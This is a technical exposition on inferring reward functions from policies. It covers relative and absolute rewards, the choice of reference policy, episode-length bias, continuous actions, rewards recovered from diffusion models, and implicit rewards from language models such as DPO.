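The absolute reward also has two versions when states have different numbers of actions. In a single choice among n actions, β log π(a) and β log(nπ(a)) differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the policy. Over many steps with deterministic transitions, adding up β log π(a|s) along a trajectory gives β log P(τ), which is, up to a constant, the reward relative to a reference that is uniform over trajectories. Adding up β log(n(s)π(a|s)), where n(s) is the number of actions in state s, gives the reward relative to a step-uniform reference. The first version reproduces the expert's policy if the new agent trains with the entropy bonus, and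 the second does if the agent trains with the divergence penalty. Combining the second version with an entropy bonus makes the agent favor states with many actions, even if the expert didn't.

Potential shaping can sometimes account for the extra terms. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove that a bounded reward is pure shaping exactly when all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same discounted return. The extra terms fail this test in the example of the two roads from home, because one road leads to a penalty of γβ log 2 and the other to a penalty of γβ log 8. A potential of −β log n(s) would cancel the penalty in each state, but it would also add a penalty of γβ log n(s′) for entering the next one.

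The test succeeds if the agent cannot affect how many actions it will have later. Suppose the agent alternates between states with two actions and states with eight, whatever it does. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, a potential of −13.5 in the two-action states and −14.2 in the eight-action states cancels every penalty.

### Episodes that the agent can end

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to the return of an episode of T steps, or c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with discount factor γ. If all episodes have the same length, they gain the same amount and the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The same is true of endless discounted episodes, which all gain c/(1 − γ). If the agent can decide when to stop, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter episodes.

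The same problem can affect shaping. Jenner and colleagues show that shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return of a T-step trip. The first term depends on when and where the agent stops. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the potential to be zero in all terminal states, because otherwise shaping could change which policy is optimal. On an endless trip, adding c at every step is shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ), but if trips can end, that potential violates the requirement to be zero in terminal states.

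The two versions of the absolute reward can lead to opposite behavior over many steps. Suppose a driver takes the highway 73% of the time at a two-way junction, and an engineer trains a new agent on the driver's absolute reward with no entropy bonus or penalty. If the reward is β log(2π), the agent gets 0.38β each time it takes the highway, so it will circle back to the junction forever if it can. If the reward is β log π, it gets −0.31β each time and stops as soon as it can. The agent does neither if the engineer keeps the matching bonus or penalty, because copying the driver then gives a net reward of exactly zero at every step.

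*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analyses this bias in imitation methods that train a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. One common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is never negative. In the paper's example, the expert goes from one state to a second and then to the goal, but a learner can go back once from the second state to the first before finishing. With the classifier trained to convergence on this detour, each step from the first state to the second earns 0.69, the step to the goal earns 1.10 and the step backwards earns about zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 in total and the detour earns 2.44.

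Another reward in this family is log D − log(1 − D). For an ideal classifier, it equals the log of how often the expert makes a given step divided by how often the learner does, so it is a relative reward whose reference is the learner. It can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues observe that it tends to be negative early in training, when the classifier can easily distinguish the learner from the expert. Since most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, learners often finish early to avoid further penalties.

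They fix this by treating the end of an episode as a state the agent never leaves, and learning a reward for that state too. A constant added to every reward then also applies after the episode ends, so it is harmless again. Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes for comparing algorithms. They cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a simulated hopping robot can look competent after training only on a fixed positive reward for each step before it falls. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for the problem with two tasks. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prolongs episodes, or always ends them, does well on one and badly on the other.

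### Small errors on long trips

Suppose a trip passes 50 junctions, each with a main road and a back road, and the reference policy takes the main road 55% of the time. The policy's entropy at each junction is 99.3% of the maximum. The relative reward is 0.095β too low for the main road and 0.105β too high for the back road. These errors would hardly matter in a single choice.

The errors add up to −4.8β for a driver who takes the main road throughout and +5.3β for one who takes the back road throughout, so the comparison between the two trips is off by about 10β. Suppose a driver with no habit gets a reward of 8β for taking the main road all the way and has no other preferences. The relative reward for the whole trip then puts the all-main-road trip about 2β behind the all-back-road trip.

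On most trips the errors largely cancel. If a driver flips a coin at each junction, the total error is typically less than β. But an agent that maximises the relative reward has a reason to seek out trips on which the errors all have the same sign. If the error at each step is at most εβ, the total error can reach Tεβ after T steps, or εβ/(1 − γ) on an endless discounted trip.

Errors in the estimate of the expert's policy also add up. The KL divergence between two policies' distributions over trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the first policy's trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They compare the learned policy's divergence from the expert's policy with that of the best policy such rewards can produce, and prove that the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated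 trajectories. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning, which measured error differently, shrank only as 1/√n and grew with the square of the trajectory's length. The new bound still applies to an average over the expert's trajectories, so it allows large errors on trajectories the expert rarely follows.

### When chance affects the next state

As in relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, comparing two policies on a given trajectory cancels the probabilities of random transitions, so the log-ratio is still the sum of log(π/μ) over the steps. Going from a reward to a distribution over trajectories is harder. Without random transitions or discounting, a soft-optimal agent follows each trajectory with probability proportional to Q(τ) exp(return/β). With random transitions, there may be no policy that produces this distribution, because the agent can't control their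 outcomes.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1 or try a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. With β = 1 and no discounting, the formula gives the safe path a weight of e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the failed shortcut almost zero. It therefore predicts that a third of agents take the shortcut and that nearly all of that third succeed. A soft-optimal agent compares an expected reward of −49.5 with a certain reward of 1 and almost never takes the shortcut. An observer who relied on the formula would have to explain the agent's choice by assuming that it dislikes the shortcut itself.

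Ziebart and colleagues proposed the formula for random transitions only as an approximation, for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Boularias and colleagues' method uses a distribution of the same form, and it worked on their racetrack, where attempts to change speed succeed only 20% of the time when the car is going fast. The formula can therefore work despite considerable randomness, at least if the agent has little to gain from gambling.

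Maximising the entropy of a whole trajectory encourages actions with unpredictable results, because it includes the entropy of the transitions as well as that of the agent's actions. Causal entropy avoids this problem by adding up only the entropy of the agent's action at each step, given the information available at that step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the effect of including transition entropy by making movement random in one of four rooms. The more weight they gave to transition entropy, the more the room attracted the agent, although agents with some discount factors avoided it.

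Because of chance, the relative reward of a trajectory can also differ from the return the agent collects. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for a soft-optimal agent with an entropy bonus and no discounting, the sum of β log π over a trajectory equals its return, minus the best value expected at the start, minus a luck term that averages to zero. An agent that takes the shortcut gets the same sum whether it ends up with 1 or −100. The sum therefore reflects the quality of the agent's decisions, and over a few trips it can differ greatly from the return.

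### Which entropy has to be high

A reference policy that is close to uniform in a state is enough to compare the rewards of two actions in that state. The single-choice case's condition on every action applies there unchanged, and the policy's behaviour in other states does not matter.

A state's value depends on everything that can happen after it. Suppose an observer knows the agent's reward, computes the value function with reference μ, and reports it as though the reference were uniform. By the exchange rule, this is like changing the reward at each step by β log(n(s)μ(a|s)). If that change is never larger than εβ, the values are off by at most εβ/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1, this bound is β at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10β at 0.99. To keep this error small, the reference needs an entropy close to log n(s) in every state the agent can reach, including states the reference rarely visits.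 If the number of actions varies, the observer must also say whether the values come from an entropy bonus or a divergence penalty, because the two can rank states differently.

For the return of a whole trajectory, how much entropy the reference needs depends on what the return is compared with. If the observer wants the reward relative to choosing uniformly at each step, the reference's entropy must be high at every step, and the error allowed per step shrinks as the trip gets longer. Over 50 two-way junctions, the total error stays below 0.5β if the reference takes each road between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time.

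If the observer wants a reward that treats all trajectories as equally likely to begin with, the entropy over trajectories has to be high. In a deterministic environment, the single-choice condition applies with the number of trajectories in place of the number of actions. Fifty two-way junctions allow about 10¹⁵ routes, so the entropy gap would have to be far too small to measure from samples. The observer would instead have to read the reference's probabilities at each junction and multiply them along the route.

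## Continuous actions and rewards taken from diffusion models

Some actions are continuous, such as how far a driver presses the accelerator or how hard a robot drives each motor. A policy gives each such action a density, which is the probability of a small interval around the action divided by the interval's width. The soft-optimal formulas still hold with densities in place of probabilities. But the uniform policy loses the special status it had in a list of n actions, because which policy is uniform now depends on how the actions are measured.

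### Throttle and squared throttle

Let u be a car's throttle, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and suppose a second observer records v = u². A policy that is uniform in u sets the throttle below 0.1 10% of the time, but a policy that is uniform in v does so only 1% of the time, because u < 0.1 means v < 0.01. The second policy has density 2u with respect to u.

Dividing any density over u by 2u, the rate at which v changes with u, converts it to a density over v. This divides π and μ by the same number, so the ratio π/μ and the relative reward don't change. The absolute reward does change, because each observer compares the driver with a different uniform policy.

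Suppose the driver's density in u is 6u(1 − u), which is highest at half throttle. In v it becomes 3(1 − u), which is highest when the throttle is closed. The two observers report these absolute rewards:

| Throttle u | Absolute reward, measured in u | Absolute reward, measured in u² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.62β | 0.99β |
| 0.5 | 0.41β | 0.41β |
| 0.9 | −0.62β | −1.20β |

The first observer concludes that the driver likes half throttle, while the second concludes that the driver likes to coast. The first observer would get exactly the numbers in the right-hand column by measuring reward relative to a policy that is uniform in squared throttle.

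The problem arises because the change of variable stretches some parts of the throttle range more than others, much as counting the highway's lanes separately gave the highway extra weight. Recording the throttle as a percentage would have done no harm, since it stretches every part equally. The entropy gap also depends on the variable. The policy that is uniform in v has a gap of zero when measured in v, but log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.19 when measured in u. Its density in u falls to zero at closed throttle, where the error in the relative reward is unbounded.

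An absolute reward for a continuous action therefore still depends on a choice of measure, which sets how much weight each part of the action's range gets before anyone looks at the behaviour. The designers of an agent trained with an entropy bonus made this choice by computing the entropy in particular units, but nobody has made it for a human driver.

The same question arises with robot controllers. In the networks that Watson and colleagues use, each motor command starts as a random variable z with a bell-shaped distribution, and a = tanh(z) squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. They make the reference uniform in a. In terms of z, that reference is a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 0.9, and no policy can be uniform over all values of z, because z is unbounded. Using the log-density of z instead of a lowers the reward of a nearly full command (a = 0.99) by 3.9β relative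 to a command of zero, because tanh maps large values of z to values of a that are close together near the limit.

 

Scherer and colleagues penalise the new policy for diverging from the cloned one, as measured by the KL divergence. Both policies use the same squashing function, whose effect cancels in the ratio of their probability densities, so the KL divergence is the same before and after squashing. They can therefore compute it exactly from the two Gaussians instead of estimating it from samples.

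Densities also have no upper limit. With n discrete actions, the reward relative to a uniform reference is at most β log n, but a bell curve's peak rises without bound as the curve narrows, so a very confident cloned policy produces enormous rewards. Watson and colleagues cap the reward by adding a small constant to the policy's variance. On tasks with a goal, they then subtract the cap so that every reward is negative and the robot no longer gains by taking longer to reach the goal.

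### How wide a bell curve has to be

The most common reference for continuous actions is a Gaussian, the standard bell curve. With centre m and width (standard deviation) σ, its log-density is a constant minus (a − m)²/(2σ²). Within a distance R of the centre, the log-density therefore varies by at most

R²/(2σ²).

Replacing a uniform reference with this one changes the reward difference between any two actions in that range by at most β times this number. The number depends only on the ratio of R to σ, so it is the same whether both are expressed as percentages or as fractions.

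In this example, motor commands range from −1 to 1 and the reference is centred on zero, so R = 1. The expert's policy is a bell curve centred on 0.3 with a width of 0.2. The table shows how the reference's width affects which action has the highest relative reward.

| Reference width σ | Largest variation in log-density | Action with the highest relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
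| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1 (the limit) |

The widest reference gives the highest relative reward to the expert's most likely command. Narrower references move the highest reward further from zero, because their density falls with distance from zero, which raises the ratio π/μ. Once the reference is narrower than the expert's distribution, its density falls faster than the expert's, and the relative reward is highest at the edge of the range, for commands the expert almost never chooses.

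The variation adds up over motors, so a robot arm with seven motors, like those in Scherer and colleagues' simulations, has up to seven times the variation of a single motor. Keeping it below 0.1 then requires a width of about 5.9 instead of 2.2.

The calculation above still holds if a very wide Gaussian is cut off at the limits of the range and rescaled. It doesn't hold if out-of-range commands are moved to the nearest limit, because with σ = 10 this puts 92% of the probability on the two extreme commands. With squashing, a Gaussian of width 1 in z gives a density between 0.80 and 1.53 times the uniform density for commands up to 99.5% of full strength.

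### Scores and diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images, movements or whole trajectories by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, engineers add noise to real examples and have a network estimate the noise. This estimate gives them the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and it is longer where the log-density is steeper. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ², the score at a is −(a − m)/σ², which points towards the mean.

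Scores suit reward inference because they remove the unknown shift. The term β log Z is the same for every action, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of the relative reward for a single choice is

β × (score of π − score of μ).

A uniform reference has a score of zero inside its range. At a distance of 1 from the centre, a Gaussian reference has a score with magnitude 0.01 if its standard deviation is 10, and 100 if its standard deviation is 0.1.

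Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, use the score of a single diffusion policy. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, so the score is the gradient of the expert's Q-values divided by β. They name no reference policy, but the entropy bonus implies a uniform one.

A network that outputs arrows directly can produce arrows that form a loop. Following them would mean preferring one action to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which no reward can represent. Ji and colleagues avoid this by training a network to output a single number, the energy, and using its gradient as the score. They prove that if every arrow is off by at most η, the inferred preference between two actions, in units of β, is off by at most η times the distance between the actions.

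Their method leaves an unknown offset in each state, so it can rank actions within a state but can't compare actions across states. They call the ranking within a state exact, which is true in the units in which the expert's entropy bonus applies. In other units the ranking can change, as it did when the driver's best throttle moved from half to zero. The difference between two policies' scores avoids this problem because a change of units adds the same term to both scores.

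### The relative reward of two diffusion models

Nuti and colleagues compare a base model with an expert model, both trained on trajectories. They start from a technique that steers a diffusion model by adding the gradient of a function ρ to the model's score at each denoising step, which pushes samples towards higher values of ρ. They ask which ρ would turn the base model into the expert.

They prove that exactly one added push makes the base model reproduce the expert's whole denoising process. Apart from a factor set by the noise schedule, that push is the expert's score minus the base's, s₂ − s₁. If both scores are exact, they are the gradients of log p₂ and log p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' densities. Then

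ρ(x) = log [p₂(x)/p₁(x)] + constant,

which is the relative reward of a trajectory x with β = 1. Nuti and colleagues write ρ as the sum of the score differences along a path from an arbitrary starting point to x. Every path gives the same total, and choosing another starting point changes only the constant.

Trained networks have errors, so the difference between their outputs may not be the gradient of anything. In that case Nuti and colleagues take the closest field of arrows that is a gradient, measured by squared distance. They prove that there is exactly one, provided the squared difference has a finite total. A relative reward function is then any function whose gradient comes within a chosen tolerance of that field. They train a network ρ_θ to minimise

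E ‖∇ρ_θ(x_t, t) − [s₂(x_t, t) − s₁(x_t, t)]‖²,

where x_t is a trajectory with noise of level t added, and the average runs over noise levels and examples. To get a reward for each step, they build ρ_θ as the average of a smaller network's output over the steps of the trajectory.

This training needs no simulator and no repeated policy optimisation. But the loss constrains the reward's slope only where noisy examples fall. If the examples form two separate groups, the difference in reward between the groups depends on the slope in the gap between them. Adding noise helps fill the gap, but it also blurs the two densities being compared.

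The paper's sign convention changes between sections. In the background section, a step is optimal with probability e^(−r), so a lower r is better. The function ρ, however, is the logarithm of the probability of being optimal, so a higher ρ is better. In an appendix, Nuti and colleagues report that in practice they match the gradient to the base model's denoised estimate minus the expert's, and note that this involves another change of sign. In the results below, a higher reward means that a trajectory is more typical of the expert.

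### Finding goals and steering robots

In the maze experiments, a ball rolls through one of four mazes. Nuti and colleagues trained 32 expert models, one for each of eight goals in each maze, and learned a relative reward for each expert with five random seeds. The reward's highest point lay within one grid cell of the true goal in 78% of the 160 cases. With 10,000 recorded steps instead of 10 million, it still did so in 75% of 24 cases.

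Agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards earned, on average, 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. The share was about 80% in the two simple mazes and 65–69% in the two larger ones. An agent acting at random earns almost nothing.

For three simulated robots that have to run forward, the base model came from low-scoring behaviour and the expert model from high-scoring behaviour. Nuti and colleagues steered the base with the learned reward, then used the same reward to steer models that had played no part in learning it:

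| Robot | Original base | Steered | New weak base | Steered | New medium base | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| Hopper | 24.7 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Walker2D | 28.2 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 96.1 | 102.1 |
| Mean | 27.8 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 71.4 | 78.8 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains for the weak bases were small, and much of the average comes from Walker2D. In theory, a perfect relative reward would have turned the original base into the expert. For comparison, Nuti and colleagues also steered the bases with a classifier trained to tell base trajectories from expert ones. The classifier barely helped the original base (27.8 on average) and raised the medium one to 75.7, though on HalfCheetah it slightly beat the relative reward.

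The gains with the medium base are a little surprising, since the reward describes how the expert differs from a weak model. The exchange rule implies that the reward for the medium model should instead be log(p_expert/p_medium). The reward used also includes the medium model's existing improvements over the weak one, so it counts them twice. It can still help if further changes of the same kind keep improving performance, as they probably do when the task is to run faster.

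Nuti and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with Safe Stable Diffusion as the expert. The safe version has the same weights but steers its samples away from unwanted content. Using prompts designed to elicit inappropriate images, they learned a reward that distinguished the two models' images with over 90% accuracy. Images with high rewards were mostly harmless, and those with low rewards typically contained disturbing or hateful material.

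This reward is useful because it is relative. Both models are more likely to produce pictures than static, and the subtraction cancels that shared tendency. If both models produced some kind of harmful content equally often, the subtraction would cancel that too, so a middling reward is not evidence that an image is safe.

### An undirected reference and a beginner

In their slides, Nuti and colleagues call the maze base "undirected" and the locomotion base a "beginner". They don't compare the two as reference policies, so what follows is an inference from how they built each base.

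The maze base model travels between random points, so it has high entropy over destinations, and an expert's preference for one destination stands out. One can say "this agent wants to reach the top-left corner" without mentioning the base, and this would still be true with another undirected base. But the base is far from uniform in other respects because it already follows corridors, so the relative reward contains little information about how to get around walls.

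The beginner has habits that matter for the task. Suppose that in some posture both the beginner and the expert bend the knee 80% of the time. The relative reward is then zero whether or not the knee bends. Relative to a policy that bends the knee half the time, the reward would be 0.47 for bending it and −0.92 for not bending it. The zero reward is no problem when steering the beginner, because the beginner already bends the knee. But a new robot trained from scratch would get no reward for bending the knee, and might never learn to walk well enough for the rest of the reward to matter.

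A description of the locomotion reward therefore has to mention the poor runner as well as the expert, because the reward measures what the expert does more often than the poor runner. The published experiments can't test this reading, because Nuti and colleagues trained agents from scratch only in the mazes and steered base models only in the running tasks. Training a robot from scratch on the locomotion reward would test it directly.

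### Subtracting a known reference

Chen and colleagues choose reference policies whose scores have a formula, so they need a diffusion model only for the expert. Their "loop-free" method runs its stages in order without going back to retrain a policy, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning methods alternate between improving a reward and retraining a policy on it.

They train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, subtract the reference's score from its score, and fit a network Q whose gradient with respect to the action satisfies

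∇Q(s, a)/β = score of π − score of μ.

For a uniform reference, the last term is zero. With a Gaussian reference, subtracting the score adds (a − m)/σ², a vector pointing away from the reference's centre. The same effect moved the best command outward in the earlier table.

Next they find V(s), the number for which exp([Q − V]/β) averages to one over the reference's actions. This is the soft Bellman equation for V, rearranged. They choose the offset in each state, which the gradients leave unknown, to keep the implied rewards small in mean square, and they set the value to zero in states where the task has ended. That choice is a normalisation, like the least-squares rule described earlier, and the demonstrations can't confirm it. The reward is then Q(s, a) − γV(s′). In most of their tests, the procedure ran two to three times faster than the fastest rival.

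While fitting Q, Chen and colleagues also require each demonstrated action to score higher than slightly altered versions of it. This requirement suits a uniform reference better than a narrow one. With a narrow reference, the relative reward can keep rising beyond the expert's favourite action, and the requirement then conflicts with the gradients.

The diffusion model gives the score of the expert's policy after it has been blurred by noise, but Chen and colleagues subtract the score of an unblurred reference. For a Gaussian reference of width 0.1 and noise of the same width, the unblurred score is twice the blurred one. With the same noise and a reference of width 10, the difference is negligible. Nuti and colleagues avoid the mismatch by comparing both models at the same noise level. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the noise by eight and left everything else at its default setting,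 success in their simplest maze fell from 98% to 68%.

Their comparison of two references, whose averages appeared earlier, looks like this with the variation between runs included:

| Task | Uniform reference | Gaussian reference | Expert | Uniform, share of expert | Gaussian, share of expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 ± 28 | 208 ± 7 | 316 ± 1 | 90% | 66% |
| Walker | 4,933 ± 53 | 4,722 ± 230 | 5,861 ± 74 | 84% | 81% |
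| Hopper | 3,414 ± 210 | 3,868 ± 80 | 4,098 ± 248 | 83% | 94% |

The gap on Walker is smaller than one standard deviation of the Gaussian runs, so it is weak evidence for either reference. The gaps on Swimmer and Hopper are more than twice the larger standard deviation, and they go in opposite directions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference changes how the reward should be interpreted and can change the recovered reward itself. Their Gaussian reference was an untrained soft actor-critic network, and they don't report the Gaussian's width. Such networks usually squash their output, so the reference could have been nearly uniform or sharply peaked, depending on that width.

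### References that become too certain

An untrained reference network at least contains no assumptions about the task. Many engineers instead fit the reference to demonstrations, and Rudner and colleagues explain why a fitted network becomes so certain in states the demonstrations never reach. The training objective measures only how well the network matches the recorded actions, so training uses the network's capacity for that, and nothing keeps the variance high in other states. In their experiments, the variance away from the demonstrations kept falling as training continued.

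One experiment measured how much a low-variance reference harms learning. The reference's average action was good enough to earn 60% of the best possible return, and its variance was fixed at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the KL penalties and gradients grew and the agent learned worse. Still smaller variances made the gradients too large for the computer to represent.

With these variances, the Gaussian reference's log-density one unit from the centre is 50, 100 or 500 below its peak. A relative reward computed against this reference would favour an action at that distance over the central one by an extra 50β, 100β or 500β, whatever the expert wanted.

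A minimum variance didn't solve the problem, since all of Rudner and colleagues' fitted networks already had one of about 0.01. They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They compared several references that had the same average actions and differed only in uncertainty, on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door. Agents trained with the networks' uncertainty succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's succeeded almost every time. Training with the Gaussian process took about four times as long with 15,000 data points.

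A Gaussian process reference is narrow near the demonstrations and wide far from them. This also helps reward inference, because the relative reward comes closer to the absolute reward in unfamiliar states. But the meaning of the reward then varies from state to state, and anyone reporting it should say so.

Watson and colleagues later applied the same idea to the other half of the ratio, the expert's policy. They have to learn this policy, although their reference is uniform by design. In unfamiliar states, an ordinary network tends to output commands at the limits of the range. They therefore approximate a Gaussian process with a neural network whose wide last layer uses periodic functions, so that its predictions return to the reference away from the data. The approximation is imperfect, and they sometimes have to correct the reward during training to stop the agent from exploiting false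 peaks.

Scherer and colleagues kept this design for their work with pi-0.5. Their method raised success on a simulated threading task from 14% to 92%, and it was the only one tested that did no worse than the pretrained model on all six tasks. It made no significant progress on the hardest task, a long assembly. They warn that the method reinforces flaws in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. A uniform policy almost never holds still, so if a demonstrator pauses before each grasp, pausing gets a large positive reward.

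## Rewards read from language models

A language model before and after a round of fine-tuning makes a natural pair of policies to compare. Let x be a prompt, y a complete response, μ the starting model and π the fine-tuned one. If π is soft-optimal for some reward, the earlier formula for a single choice gives that reward as

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Researchers call the first term the implicit reward. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so anyone with both models can add up the log-ratios token by token. The second term depends only on the prompt, and nobody can compute it in practice, because Z(x) sums over every possible response.

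### From preference pairs to an implicit reward

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula into a training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The standard way to train a language model on human preferences was then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers ask people which of two responses they prefer, fit a separate network called a reward model to many such choices, and train the language model to maximise that network's score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Under this assumption, people choose a response whose reward is higher by 1 about 73% of the time.

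DPO skips the reward model by putting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) cancels, and training adjusts π until the formula matches people's choices. *GIFT* (2025) notes that this shortcut limits DPO to learning from pairs of responses, so it cannot use a score given to a single response.

Researchers have since used the implicit reward to choose training data, rank responses, and score single steps of an argument. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, chooses data by the gap between two responses' implicit rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) extends the earlier results for a single choice, proving that a policy is soft-optimal for its own implicit reward and that this reward matches the original up to a shift for each prompt. In practice, however, the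 implicit reward is often worse than a separately trained reward model for judging responses, as described below.

### One prompt at a time

The shift makes it unsafe to compare implicit rewards across prompts. Suppose β = 1 and a starting model faces an easy question, which it usually answers correctly, and a hard one, on which it occasionally gets halfway. After ideal training, the implicit rewards are as follows:

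| Prompt | Response | Share under the starting model | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct | 90% | 1 | 0.07 |
| Easy | Worthless | 10% | 0 | −0.93 |
| Hard | Half right | 1% | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Hard | Worthless | 99% | 0 | −0.01 |

Within each prompt, the implicit rewards differ by the right amount, 1 for the easy question and 0.5 for the hard one. But the half-right response to the hard question has an implicit reward seven times as high as the correct response to the easy one. Training could hardly make the correct response to the easy question more common, since the starting model already gave it 90% of the time.

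*Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how altered inputs affect reward models, therefore ignores Z(x) only when comparing responses to the same prompt. The reward gap between two responses to one prompt doesn't contain the shift from Z(x), so researchers can compare gaps from different prompts, as the data-selection method does, if the temperature is the same throughout.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, extend this cancellation from pairs to groups. They take several responses to one prompt and subtract the group's weighted average from each reward. If R is the implicit reward of the ideal policy and the weights w add up to one, then

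r(x, yᵢ) − Σ wⱼ r(x, yⱼ) = R(x, yᵢ) − Σ wⱼ R(x, yⱼ),

because the average contains exactly one β log Z(x), which cancels the one in r(x, yᵢ). They then train the model to make the right-hand side match the left. In the example, with equal weights on the two responses, both sides come to ±0.5 for the easy question and ±0.25 for the hard one. The weights can also favour high-scoring responses, so that in the extreme case the method measures every response against the best in its group. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on image generators, but they show that some earlier methods for language models are special cases of it.

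Centring removes Z(x) but does not recover its value. A centred reward of 0.5 means that a response beats its group's average by 0.5, so the best response in a bad group can score higher than a good response in a good group. Zhu and colleagues also divide the external rewards by their spread within the group, so the unit of reward varies from prompt to prompt too.

### Which model serves as the reference

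The reference is usually the starting model. When that model isn't available, *Reward Auditor* sets the reference probability to 1 for every response, which leaves β log π(y|x) as the reward. No policy gives every response a probability of 1, but the ranking is the same as with a reference that makes all responses equally likely, whatever their length.

Some methods update the reference during training. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate tokens against the policy that wrote the latest batch of responses, and Zhu and colleagues also keep updating their reference. The reward then measures the change since the last update. These rewards add up, since log(π₃/π₁) = log(π₃/π₂) + log(π₂/π₁), so each one can be small while the total drift is large. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by separately penalizing departures from the original pretrained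 model.

*RLP* (2025) applies the log-ratio to text that the model has to predict. The model writes out its reasoning before it predicts the next token. Its reward is the log-probability it then gives to the true next token, minus the log-probability from a baseline copy that predicts without reasoning. A reward of zero means that the reasoning didn't help. The reward doesn't depend on how probable the reasoning itself was.

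Two papers from 2025 derive rewards from ordinary training on text, with no preference data. One uses an implicit uniform reference over tokens, and the other uses a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning as its reference.

### A reward from one model's logits

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward from only one language model. It assumes that the training text came from an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, which makes the implied reference policy uniform over tokens.

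A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and converts logits f(s, a) to probabilities by taking exp(f(s, a)/α) and rescaling, where α is the temperature. This is the soft-optimal formula for a uniform reference, with logits in place of Q-values. Next-token training looks for the logits that make the training text most probable. An earlier method, inverse soft Q-learning, looks for the Q-values that make an expert's actions most probable, so on a text dataset the two searches have the same solution. With V(s) = α log Σ exp(f(s, a)/α), the soft Bellman equations then give a reward for each token:

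r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Summed over a whole response, all the V terms except V(x) cancel, so the total reward is α log π(y|x) + V(x). For a given prompt, this reward ranks responses by their probability under the model.

The reward for a single token is less certain than the derivation suggests. Adding the same number to all the logits in one state changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, but it changes V there, and so moves reward between the token chosen in that state and the one before it. Li, Xu and colleagues accept that nobody can bound the error in the reward itself, so they bound the error in comparisons instead. The error in the predicted probability that one response beats another is at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. For 500 tokens and α = 1, this bound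 is below 1, and therefore informative, only if ε is below 0.004.

The assumption about the expert matters more. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal training data among the method's premises. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the same derivation, describes the resulting reward as capturing the logical consistency of the data. The mathematics supports only the weaker claim that the reward is high for whatever is common in similar contexts. If a misconception is more common in the training text than its correction, the misconception gets the higher reward. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that training on this reward could amplify a model's biases.

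The test used RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. The method and the generative verifier both use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The verifier's score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when prompted to say whether a response is good. The numbers are percentages of correct picks, and the average is over easy, normal and hard pairs.

| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
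|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of one model | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork, trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B, trained reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
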